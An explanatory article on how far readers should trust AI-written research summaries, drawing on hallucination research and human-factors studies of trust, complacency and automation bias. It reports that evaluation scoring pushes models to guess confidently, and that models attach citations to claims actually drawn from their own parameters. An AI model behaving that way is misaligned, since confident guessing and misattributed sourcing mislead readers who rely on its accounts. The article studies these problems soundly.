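# Calibrating Trust in AI-Generated Research Summaries

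## What is an AI-generated research summary, and what does it mean to rely on one?

An AI-generated research summary is an account of what studies have found on a question, written on request by a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). It can be anywhere from a sentence to many pages long. Clinicians, policy analysts and researchers use such summaries instead of reading the studies themselves or finding a review by someone who has. Among American physicians, this is now the most common use of AI at work. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 39% of respondents used AI for summaries of medical research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. The exact share is uncertain because the physicians volunteered for the survey and reported their own habits, and the category includes summaries both with and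 without references.

A reader who uses a summary in place of the evidence depends on a machine's work without checking it. Human factors research, the study of how people work with technology, has examined this kind of dependence for four decades, mostly in settings such as aviation and process control. Its central recommendation is that people should match their trust in a system to how well it can do the job.

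Suppose a hospital physician wants to know whether a programme that prepares patients for discharge reduces readmissions. The physician asks a chatbot and gets one confident paragraph saying that trials show such programmes cut readmissions by about 20%. The paragraph names no study, and the physician has to decide how much to rely on that figure.

### What makes a review of evidence checkable

The traditional way to answer the physician's question is evidence synthesis, whose best-known form is the systematic review. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) defines evidence synthesis as research that uses systematic, replicable methods to evaluate all the available evidence on a specific question. Cochrane, an international non-profit network, publishes a handbook for its reviewers. *Chapter I* of the handbook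 (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024) describes the main safeguard, which is that reviewers write down their methods and the criteria a study must meet before they start. Otherwise, they could choose studies because they liked the results.

Cochrane has reviewed a question very close to the physician's. *Discharge planning from hospital* covers 33 randomised trials, with 12,242 participants, comparing an individual discharge plan with routine discharge. The authors searched the main databases on 20 April 2021, and two of them analysed the data independently. For readmission, they pooled 17 trials with 5,126 participants and found a risk ratio of 0.89 over an average of three months. A risk ratio is the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other, so 0.89 means about 11% fewer readmissions with a plan. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.81 to 0.97, a reduction of 3% to 19%,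 and the authors rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate.

The chatbot's 20% falls just outside that interval but could still be correct, because it might refer to a broader kind of programme, to other patients, or to trials that appeared after April 2021. It is also unclear whether the 20% is a relative reduction or a reduction in percentage points. If 25 patients in 100 normally come back, the first would leave 20 and the second would leave 5. The physician can't settle any of these points from the chatbot's paragraph, whereas a reader of the Cochrane review can look them up.

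That difference comes from reporting rules as much as from diligence. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) lists 27 items that a systematic review should report, including the inclusion and exclusion criteria, the full search strategy for every database with the date of the last search, and the number of people who screened each record. The review should also cite every included study, as well as those that nearly qualified, with the reasons for leaving them out. A sceptic could rerun the search, or open one of the 17 trials and compare its figures with those in the review. Very few readers will ever do this, but because some can, a mistake in the review tends to come to light.

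A review that can be checked may still be wrong, and Page and colleagues warn against using their list to judge how well a review was carried out. People also make mistakes, and Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that a single person screening abstracts has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. Few physicians can wait for a full review, which often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol, according to Cumpston and colleagues.

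*Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) argues that a systematic review gets its authority from its method rather than its appearance. The search is documented, the criteria are explicit, and a researcher has read the evidence and takes responsibility for the claims. Language models can now produce text that looks like a systematic review without following this method.

### How a language model writes a summary

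OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that a model is trained by processing a very large amount of text and repeatedly predicting the next word. For "Instead of turning left, she turned ___" its early predictions are close to random. Each round of training slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, and the predictions improve over millions of sentences. When a user asks a question, the model writes an answer one word at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. Several words are usually plausible, and the model selects among them partly at random, so the same question can yield different answers. A physician who asked twice might get 20% the first time and 15% the second.

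The chatbot's 20% comes from regularities in a great deal of writing about hospitals, trials and percentages. OpenAI's *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) calls the company's models "learning machines, not databases", though it concedes that they occasionally repeat training text, most often text that appears on many websites. The company has an interest in this description, since the same post defends its use of public writing for training. Even so, nothing inside the model corresponds to a folder of 33 trials. The 20% may well agree with what the trials found. But if the chatbot ran no search, the physician has no list of included studies to ask for, and a request for references would only prompt more prediction.

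Why such a process yields false statements as well as true ones is the subject of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. ("Hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible falsehood in a model's output.) Their argument starts from a simpler task, in which a classifier sees a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and random errors and has to sort them. Any language model can serve as such a classifier, by counting as valid whatever it gives a high enough probability. This lets the authors tie the two error rates together:

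err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") is the share of statements it would misclassify as valid or erroneous. |V| and |E| count the possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies. For a person's birthday, for example, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the bound's middle term is tiny. The paper argues that δ is also small after pretraining, the main stage of training on text. No pattern in language separates a right birthday from a wrong one, so err_iiv is large for any birthday missing from the training text. The model will therefore make errors even if that text contains no false statements. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays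 wrong.

Models probably reproduce research findings less reliably than spelling but more reliably than people's birthdays. Cochrane's pooled estimate must appear on many web pages, so a model has a fair chance of reproducing it. The result of one small trial in one region may appear only once or twice, which would make it much harder to reproduce, like a birthday.

The confident tone has a partly separate cause. After pretraining, developers refine the model further and measure progress on tests, most of which give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models from that year on a test of factual questions. The older model was right slightly more often (24% against 22%), so it ranks higher on accuracy alone, but it was also wrong much more often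 (75% against 26%) because it almost never declined to answer. OpenAI does not think hallucination is inevitable, since a model can abstain.

A system can also fetch documents before it writes. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection, adds passages from the studies it finds to the model's input, and instructs the model to base its answer on them. The model still writes by predicting words. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on linking generated text to evidence and found that this was the dominant design. Other systems write the answer first and then look for sources to attach. Neither procedure is a systematic review, because retrieval typically returns the few passages that best match the query, and nobody has decided in advance which studies should count.

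### Three kinds of summary

What matters to a reader is what arrives on the screen, and there the products fall into three kinds.

An *unsourced summary*, such as the physician's paragraph, names no studies that a reader could check. The label describes the text, not how it was produced, because a system may have retrieved documents without showing them. Schreieder and colleagues found a few designs that generate citations only for internal use. A model that works from its parameters may also name sources. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model on documents together with their identifiers, so that it can name them later without a search.

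A *cited summary* includes references. If the physician had received one, the 20% might have come with an author and year in brackets. The reference may be real and relevant, real but irrelevant, or nonexistent, since a model working without retrieval can produce a reference the same way it produces any other text. To find out which, the physician has to locate the study and read enough of it to find the figure.

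In a *passage-linked summary*, every claim links to the passage that is supposed to support it. The physician clicks on the 20% and sees the sentence in the trial report. This is still uncommon in research on such systems. Most of the work Schreieder and colleagues surveyed cites whole documents or paragraphs, and only 12% cites single sentences.

Even when a summary links a claim to a passage, the claim may not have come from that passage. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested this by taking a fact that appeared both in a model's answer and in the retrieved passages, replacing it throughout the passages with a false value, and asking the question again. A model writing from the passages should then report the false value, so if it repeated the original, it must have drawn on its parameters. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from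 the parameters, and in the four models that cited reliably, those claims carried citations about as often as the rest. Automatic checkers that test whether a passage supports a claim could not tell the two groups apart. These rates will not transfer directly to a current chatbot, because the models were small by the standards of late 2026 and the rates varied with the size of the substitution. On two of the models, changing a date by only a few years lowered the rates to 4.6% and 8.5%.

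If the linked passage supports a claim, it may not matter much where that one claim came from. It does matter for the summary as a whole, because a review protocol exists to ensure that evidence is gathered before a conclusion is drawn, and a system that generates an answer and then finds a passage to support it reverses that order. The physician would see one trial that found 20% but not the ones that found no effect.

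### Trust, reliance and capability

Human factors research distinguishes trusting a source from relying on it, although the two mean much the same in everyday speech. Most of this research takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*. Trust is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of using the output or acting on it. Lee and See connect the two with a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. They object to defining trust as a behaviour because that would mix the effects of trust with those of workload or self-confidence.

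Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust or distrust. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but don't have time to engage it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study of students, includes the complaint that AI is "terrible at math", yet students relied on it anyway because nothing else was available at two in the morning. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also distinguishes trust from reliance in decisions made with AI advice, and warns that people may put high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how far people relied on an AI system but not how far they trusted it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor guide to what the physician will do.

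Reliance also comes in degrees. A physician who copies the 20% figure into a funding proposal relies on it heavily, while one who treats the same paragraph as a reason to look for a review hardly relies on the figure.

Capability, the remaining term, means how well the system performs a given task under given conditions. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls this actual trustworthiness and distinguishes it from perceived trustworthiness, which is all a user has direct access to. Capability is specific to a task, so the same chatbot may be excellent on the standard treatment for a common infection and poor on effect sizes for a topic with few studies.

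Overreliance is giving an output more weight than its reliability warrants, and under-reliance is giving it less. Both have a long history in medicine. Wong and colleagues point to radiologists who relied too heavily on computer-aided detection, and to clinicians who overrode drug-safety warnings after too many false alarms. Both definitions depend on the output's reliability, not on how things turned out. If the chatbot is wrong half the time on questions like this one, a physician who accepts the 20% without hesitation is over-relying on it, even if 20% is correct.

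### Two things called calibration

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Lee and See treat it as one part of appropriate trust, along with how sharply and how specifically trust follows changes in capability. Model calibration is the match between an AI system's stated confidence and how often it is right, so it depends only on the system. For example, a model is well calibrated if it labels a hundred claims "70% sure" and seventy of them are true.

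A reader's trust can be poorly calibrated even when the model is well calibrated, as when the reader accepts all hundred claims. A reader can also have well-calibrated trust in an overconfident model, having learned from experience that it is right about half the time and weighing its answers accordingly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises research that found larger models reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which is some evidence that a model's confidence can be usable. But the physician's summary of discharge programmes was a paragraph of prose, and it came with no stated confidence.

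Islam and colleagues asked 63 people who had briefly tried an AI system for literature reviews whether they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking, and 22 said they would. These answers were only stated intentions, and the survey did not compare them with the accuracy of the summaries, so we can't tell from it whether the 22 people's trust was misplaced.

The physician's case raises two questions about the established model of trust in automation. Can it predict whether the physician will accept the 20%, discount it, or look for the trials? And can the physician use it to decide which of these to do? It might predict the choice without helping the physician make it, because advice to match trust to capability is useful only to someone who can find out what that capability is.

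## What does the trust-in-automation model say about matching trust to capability?

The advice to match trust to capability grew out of research on industrial control. In 1987 Bonnie Muir applied theories of trust between people to machines, arguing that an operator's trust should match what the machine can do. John Lee and Neville Moray followed in 1992 and 1994 with experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust in its automatic controllers. In 2004, Lee and See combined this work with research on trust between romantic partners, colleagues and firms into a single model.

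The trust-in-automation model was meant to cover more than machinery. The paper's opening sentence lists information retrieval alongside aviation, shipping, process control and driving, and the paper defines automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". A system that summarises research does at least the first two. But the experiments behind the model mostly involved pumps, displays and alarms, whose failures an operator has some chance of noticing.

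### Trust plotted against capability

Lee and See present their central idea as a graph of trust (vertical axis) against capability (horizontal axis), with a diagonal line where the two match. Above the line is overtrust, where trust exceeds capability and can lead to overreliance. Below it is distrust, where trust falls short of capability and can lead to under-reliance. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) applies the same scheme to automated cars, where a driver with too little trust keeps control even when the automation would drive more safely. Automation bias (following automated advice in place of one's own search) moves people toward overtrust, while algorithm aversion (avoiding a system after seeing it err) moves them toward distrust.

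The graph is a diagram, not a plot of data, and its axes have no units. To use it, we need to put trust and capability on a common scale. Suppose capability is the percentage of a tool's claims that are correct, and trust is the percentage a reader expects to be correct. This simplifies trust, which is an attitude and not only an expectation. In an invented example, four readers use a summarising tool that gets 90% of its claims about drug trials right but only 50% of its claims about social policy.

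| | Drug trials | Social policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| Physician's trust | 90% | 90% |
| Policy analyst's trust | 50% | 50% |
| Researcher's trust | 72% | 68% |
| Librarian's trust | 100% | 60% |

*Calibration* is how closely a reader's trust matches the tool's capability, shown as closeness to the diagonal. The physician's trust is calibrated on drug trials but 40 points too high on social policy. The analyst's trust is calibrated on social policy but 40 points too low on drug trials, perhaps because the analyst saw the tool's policy errors first.

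*Resolution* is how far trust changes when capability changes. The tool's accuracy differs by 40 points between the two topics, and so does the librarian's trust, so the librarian has excellent resolution despite being 10 points too trusting on both. The researcher's trust differs by only 4 points. Yet over an equal mix of questions, the researcher expects 70% of the claims to be right, and 70% are. In an experiment that measured only average trust, the researcher would appear perfectly calibrated, despite expecting too little of the drug summaries and too much of the policy ones.

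*Functional specificity* is how far trust attaches to particular functions instead of the whole system. Someone might trust this tool 70% and a rival 40%, matching how often each is right overall. This person has high resolution, because they distinguish good tools from bad ones, but low functional specificity, because they trust everything a given tool does equally. Functions can also be narrower than topics. Suppose a tool nearly always reports correctly whether a treatment worked but often gets the size of the effect wrong. If its summary says a discharge programme reduced readmissions by 20%, a reader with high functional specificity will believe that readmissions fell but doubt the 20% figure.

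*Temporal specificity* is how closely trust follows changes over time and from one situation to another. Say the developer updates the tool in March and its accuracy on social policy rises from 50% to 80%. A reader with high temporal specificity expects about 80% by April, while one with low temporal specificity still expects 50% in the autumn. Similarly, if the tool's accuracy drops from 90% to 60% for a drug that came on the market last month, trust should drop for that question and recover for the next one.

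Lee and See argue that good calibration, high resolution and high specificity reduce both overreliance and under-reliance. Operators of the simulated plant showed at least some functional specificity, since a fault in one automatic controller did not lower their trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But those controllers ran separate equipment, whereas a chatbot gives its drug and policy answers in the same window and tone, so a reader gets much less help in judging them separately.

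### Performance, process and purpose

What a person knows about a system gives them a basis for their trust in it. Lee and See, following Lee and Moray, sort this information into three bases of trust.

*Performance* is what the system does, including its record and its ability at the task. A physician might trust a tool because she compared ten of its figures with the original trials and found that nine were correct. *Process* is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. The physician might know that the tool searches a register of trials before it writes. *Purpose* is why the designers built the system and whether the user is using it for that reason. A tool for helping clinicians read trials has a different purpose from a general chatbot, and faith in the designers' intentions can support trust before the physician has seen any of the tool's answers.

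People infer what they can't observe from what they can. A reader who finds nine out of ten figures accurate may infer that the tool's method is sound, and from the method that its makers intended it for serious use. A reader can also start with the purpose, inferring from a label such as "for clinicians" that the method is careful and the figures are therefore accurate. Lee and See cite a finding that people thought a television set that delivered only news provided better content than a general-purpose set. Any of these inferences can be wrong, because a tool with an admirable purpose may have a poor method, and a poor method may produce a run of correct answers on easy questions. Trust suffers when an inference conflicts with what the person then observes.

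Trust that rests on one basis is fragile because one piece of bad news can remove all its support. If the physician knows only the tool's record and the eleventh figure is badly wrong, the physician has no other reason to trust the tool. Someone who also knows that the tool searches a trial register can look for an explanation specific to that error, such as two trials with similar names, and keep trusting the tool for other questions. Lee and See cite research on trust between people for this point and extend it to machines by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable for performance and process but weaker for purpose, as they acknowledge, because a machine has no intentions of its own, only those of its designers.

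Studies disagree about the order in which the bases of trust develop. Muir expected trust in machines to develop as it does between partners, from predictability to dependability and finally to faith. When Muir and Moray tested this in 1996, they found the reverse, with faith first. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) followed the same procedure but did not reproduce that order, finding that dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust. Lee and See had already suggested that the order is not fixed and that people use whatever information they have. This could account for the 1996 result, because the operators had a written description of the automation's purpose before they had any experience of it. The explanation is useful because it can accommodate either result, but that also makes it hard to refute.

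### Reasoning, analogy and feeling

The same information can affect trust by three routes. One is the *analytic* route, in which a person reasons about evidence such as how often the tool has been right, how serious an error would be, and what its makers have to gain. This takes time and attention, and Lee and See doubt that people do it much.

The *analogical* route is easier. The person places the system in a familiar category or relies on a rule or a reputation. In one experiment on warning systems, false alarms made people slower to respond, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the effect. A physician who reads a fluent paragraph with percentages may treat it like a journal abstract because it looks like one.

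People also come to trust or distrust a system through an *affective* route, by feeling confident or uneasy about it. Lee and See consider this the dominant route, in that feelings influence reasoning more than reasoning influences feelings. Some of their evidence comes from outside automation, such as a gambling experiment in which players began to avoid risky choices before they consciously recognised the risk. In a finding closer to research summaries, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy and an informal one made it seem less so, though neither had any obvious bearing on the quality of the research.

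### The feedback loop

Lee and See describe a loop that runs from belief to trust, intention and reliance, then back to belief. A person's beliefs about a system come from a display, from colleagues or from earlier use. Their intention to rely on the system depends on trust, workload, perceived risk, the effort of using the system and confidence in their own ability. If they do rely on it, the outcome gives them new information about the system, and they revise their beliefs.

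Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned this loop into equations. Without the random noise, they are:

Belief, when the person can see how the system performs: B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₁) · [C(n−1) − B(n−1)]

Belief, when the person cannot: B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₀) · [B(0) − B(n−1)]

Trust: T(n) = (1 − s) · T(n−1) + s · B(n)

Preference for the automation: P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

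Here C is the system's true capability, SC is self-confidence, and n counts the rounds. A low b₁ means the display conveys capability clearly, and 1 is the clearest possible value. A low s means trust has a lot of inertia. b₀ sets how strongly belief returns to its starting point. The person switches to the automation when P rises above a threshold θ and switches away when P falls below −θ.

Suppose the physician from the table, who expects 90% accuracy on every topic, starts using the tool for social policy questions and checks a batch of its answers every week. Half are wrong, so C is 0.5. Let b₁ be 2, s be 0.5, θ be 0.1 and the physician's self-confidence a steady 0.7. Belief falls from 0.9 to 0.7 in the first week, then to 0.6, 0.55 and 0.525 over the next three. Trust lags behind it, at 0.8, 0.7, 0.625 and 0.575. In the third week, the physician trusts the tool less than themselves but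 still relies on it. In the fourth, the gap between trust and self-confidence passes −0.1, and the physician gives up on the tool and goes back to searching.

If the physician never checks the answers, the second belief equation applies instead. Belief starts at 0.9 and stays there, and so does trust, however many policy summaries the physician reads. For the same reason, a sceptic who starts at 0.3 and never tries the tool stays at 0.3. Lee and See point out that small differences in initial trust can therefore grow into large differences in behaviour, because one person uses the automation and learns from it while another leaves it off. People also monitor a trusted system less, so their trust can keep rising despite occasional faults.

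Gao and Lee compared a simulation based on their equations with data from 24 people who operated a later version of the pasteurisation plant over 38 four-minute trials. Across four experimental conditions, the simulation accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how the operators used automatic control. But Gao and Lee chose the six parameters partly by searching for values that fitted these data, so the result shows that the loop can reproduce the behaviour, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

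Earlier experiments summarised in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) also found that failures move trust much more than successes do, whereas the equations give good and bad surprises of the same size the same effect. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant error, perhaps because operators can learn to correct for a constant one. A summarising tool that always overstated effects by a fifth might therefore keep its readers' trust better than one that was usually exact but occasionally wildly wrong.

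### Trust compared with self-confidence

Self-confidence was added to the model because trust alone did not explain what operators did. Lee and Moray's simulated plant had two pumps and a heater, and the operator could run each one automatically or by hand. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a doctoral thesis that Moray supervised, reports four experiments with a plant of this kind. Operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control while faults came and went. In the first experiment, a fault affected trust over several trials. In the second, operators tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than their own skill, and manual control when they did not. The third experiment found the same under different faults. In the fourth, operators monitored the automation more often when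 they distrusted it.

Lee fitted a time-series model, which predicts behaviour on each trial partly from earlier trials. Its inputs were trust, self-confidence and individual bias, which is an operator's standing preference for automatic or manual control. The model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. The fit is strong, but these figures overstate what trust contributes because they also reflect individual bias, and Gao and Lee note that use also depended on previous use. For example, an operator who always leaves the heater on automatic is easy to predict without knowing how much that operator trusts the automation.

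Comparisons between people show a much weaker link between trust and use. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected published correlations between people's self-reported trust in a system and how much they used it. For the 18 people in Lee and Moray's 1992 study, the three correlations were −0.23, −0.18 and −0.17, so those who reported more trust used the automation slightly less, though with so few people there may be no real relationship. The average across studies was about 0.15, so trust explained roughly 2% of the differences in use. A journal version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also found a low average correlation. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found that workload and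 the type of task predicted how 17 military aviators used automation in a simulator, but self-reported trust did not.

These results don't necessarily contradict Lee's. The time-series analysis followed the same operators from trial to trial, and a person may well use a system more as their trust in it rises. The correlations compare different people, who also differ in self-confidence, habits and what they mean by a 7 out of 10.

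Patton also tested the comparison with self-confidence directly. About 150 students watched a truck fill with packages and had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full, while also matching package codes. An alert could tell them when to dispatch, and it was right for 13 of 15 trucks. After trying the task with and without the alert, they chose whether to have it on, once in an easy version and once in a hard one. Students who never chose the alert trusted it less than the others did and were the most confident in their own ability. Those who chose it both times were the least confident. This supports Lee and Moray, but Patton collected the ratings after each choice, so using the alert may have raised students' trust, rather than trust leading them to use it.

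The students' self-confidence was a poor guide to their performance. In the hard version, their dispatching accuracy fell from 63% to 57%, but neither their self-confidence nor their use of the alert changed significantly. Lee and See describe a clearer case, in which people were more confident in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and so performed exactly as well as they did.

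Calibrated trust therefore does not determine whether a reader should rely on a summary. Suppose a specialist and a newcomer to the field both correctly expect 70% of a tool's claims to be right. The specialist runs their own search because they believe it would do better, while the newcomer uses the summary. Both may be acting sensibly. But if the specialist's searches miss half the relevant trials, the specialist is under-relying on the tool even though their trust in it is exactly on the diagonal. Lee and See's graph does not show this because it compares trust only with the machine's capability.

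### What people do and what they ought to do

Much of the model is descriptive. The loop, the three bases, the routes to trust and the role of self-confidence are claims about how people behave, and experiments can provide evidence against them. The diagonal is normative because it represents how much people should trust a system, even if nobody's trust falls on it. Lee and See make the same distinction when they discuss reasoning from costs and probabilities, which they consider useful for working out how much trust a system deserves but doubtful as an account of how trust develops.

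The practical advice assumes that people's reliance would improve if their trust better matched the system's capability. Patton is sceptical because a weak link between trust and use limits how much calibration can improve reliance, though better calibration might still reduce the stress of depending on a system one distrusts. Later authors have revised other parts of the model.

Readers can match their trust to a tool's capability without catching every error. Lee and See accept that it can be appropriate to rely on imperfect automation and tolerate some wrong outcomes, because monitoring takes time and effort. A physician who checked every claim from a tool with 90% accuracy might spend most of the day confirming claims that were true.

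They advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. A system should show its past performance and how that performance varies with the situation, and it should reveal intermediate results in a form users can understand. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better, if people can tell when to rely on it. A tool that searched a single register of trials and listed what it found would answer fewer of the physician's questions than a chatbot, but the physician would have a better idea of which answers to use.

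## Why do people rely on automation too much or too little?

Lee and See's graph can show that a person trusts a system too much or too little, but not why. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into what are now the standard categories of use, misuse, disuse and abuse. *Use* is the choice to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions, and *disuse* is under-reliance. Designers and managers commit *abuse* when they automate what they can and leave people with the remaining tasks without asking whether anyone can do them well. A hospital would be abusing automation in this sense if it gave its physicians a summarising tool, halved their reading time and told them to verify everything, and this would probably lead to misuse.

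Parasuraman and Riley also warn that trust, workload and risk interact, and that people differ so much that it is hard to predict who will use automation and when.

### Complacency

People who supervise automation tend to stop watching it closely. Human factors researchers call this *complacency*, which an early definition describes as "a low index of suspicion". *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments that measured it in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which participants had to catch themselves.

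For some of the 40 participants, the routine's reliability stayed the same through four 30-minute sessions. For the others, it alternated every ten minutes between 56.25% and 87.5%, according to *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001). After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were catching far fewer of the malfunctions the routine missed than participants with variable reliability. This was true whether the constant level was high or low, so even a routine that missed nearly half the malfunctions made people complacent if its reliability stayed constant.

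When monitoring was the only task, participants caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Complacency therefore seems to occur only when another task competes for attention. A physician who reads a summary between patients has more such tasks than a researcher who sets aside an afternoon to check it.

Surprisingly, people with a more complacent attitude to automation can be better at detecting its failures. In *Individual Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) used a questionnaire to measure this attitude in 24 people, then had them do a similar simulation. Lee and See report that in the constant-reliability condition, the high scorers detected 53.4% of the failures and the low scorers 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation. Some research on trust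 between people also found that those who trust readily were better at predicting who deserved it.

The difference could also be due to chance, since dividing 24 people by reliability condition and then by score leaves about six in each group. Among the high scorers, Singh and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.42 between complacency and detection, so the more complacent people tended to catch fewer failures, as the simple account predicts. Neither result is secure with so few people, and a questionnaire about someone's general attitude is a doubtful predictor of how well they will monitor a particular system.

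### Automation bias

People sometimes rely on automation too much because they accept its suggestions instead of checking them. This shortcut is called automation bias, a term coined to describe a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Dzindolet and colleagues open their report with the crash of an American Airlines flight that was descending towards Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew typed part of the code for a navigation beacon into the flight computer and chose the first match it listed, without checking the beacon's position. The beacon was near Bogotá, well behind them, and the aircraft turned towards it and hit a mountain.

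The shortcut leads to two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, a physician might repeat a summary's false claim that discharge programmes cut readmissions by 20%. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out. This happens if the summary leaves out three trials that found no effect and the physician never learns of them.

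Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without a decision aid. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while responding to 100 events on a set of gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong recommendations. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

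Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Over all 100 events, however, they did better than the students without the aid, with about 89 correct responses against 84.

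These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 81% on average when it was actually 94%. Their trust, measured as an expectation, was therefore below the diagonal on Lee and See's graph, yet they relied on the aid too much when it was wrong. One likely reason is that checking the gauges took attention away from the joystick. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, though Skitka asked them about this only afterwards.

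Obvious remedies had little effect in a further experiment by Skitka with 144 students. Neither commission nor omission errors fell when students worked in pairs, when the word "Verify" appeared with each recommendation, or when students were told that they must verify the aid's recommendations. Teaching students about both kinds of error, and how to avoid them, reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but left omission errors unchanged.

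### The role of attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on how people divide their attention. A person with several things to do gives less attention to whatever the automation seems to be handling. This leads to complacency when they are monitoring a system and automation bias when they are making a decision. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so the person concludes that looking away is safe and pays even less attention the next time.

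This account explains why complacency disappeared when participants had nothing else to do. It may also explain why the "Verify" prompt failed, since a prompt doesn't give people more attention. It explains less well why some people look at the contradicting information and still follow the automation. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute this to a lapse in processing what the person sees, which requires a broad definition of "attention".

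Some of the better evidence comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on how AI affects clinical reasoning, including a study that tracked the eye movements of ten British screening readers. Each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. Their gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong. The study was small and deliberately included far more AI errors than a screening service would see. Even so, the result suggests that the absence of a prompt can lead people to miss a problem they would otherwise have found.

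Alberdi (2009) argues that calling omission errors of this kind "over-reliance" may misdescribe their causes and so lead to the wrong remedy. The usual remedies, training and new procedures, do not address every cause. Skitka's results support this argument, because training helped only with commission errors.

### Wrong suggestions and experienced radiologists

Students might follow bad advice simply because they lack the expertise to recognise it, so Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and assigned them to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers prepared a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as the output of a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next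 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Implied accuracy over the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These percentages do not show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, because the study compared them with right suggestions, which probably raised it, and not with the same radiologists reading alone. Sánchez points out that the suggestions were also wrong much more often than those from systems that hospitals use. In addition, no patient's care depended on the readings.

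The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming both describe the 40 later mammograms. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40, or 70%. The two less experienced groups did worse than that, so it is not clear that they relied on the suggestions too much overall. They rejected some that were right and accepted most that were wrong. They had trouble telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones case by case (discrimination), and trusting the suggestions more or less overall would not have fixed that.

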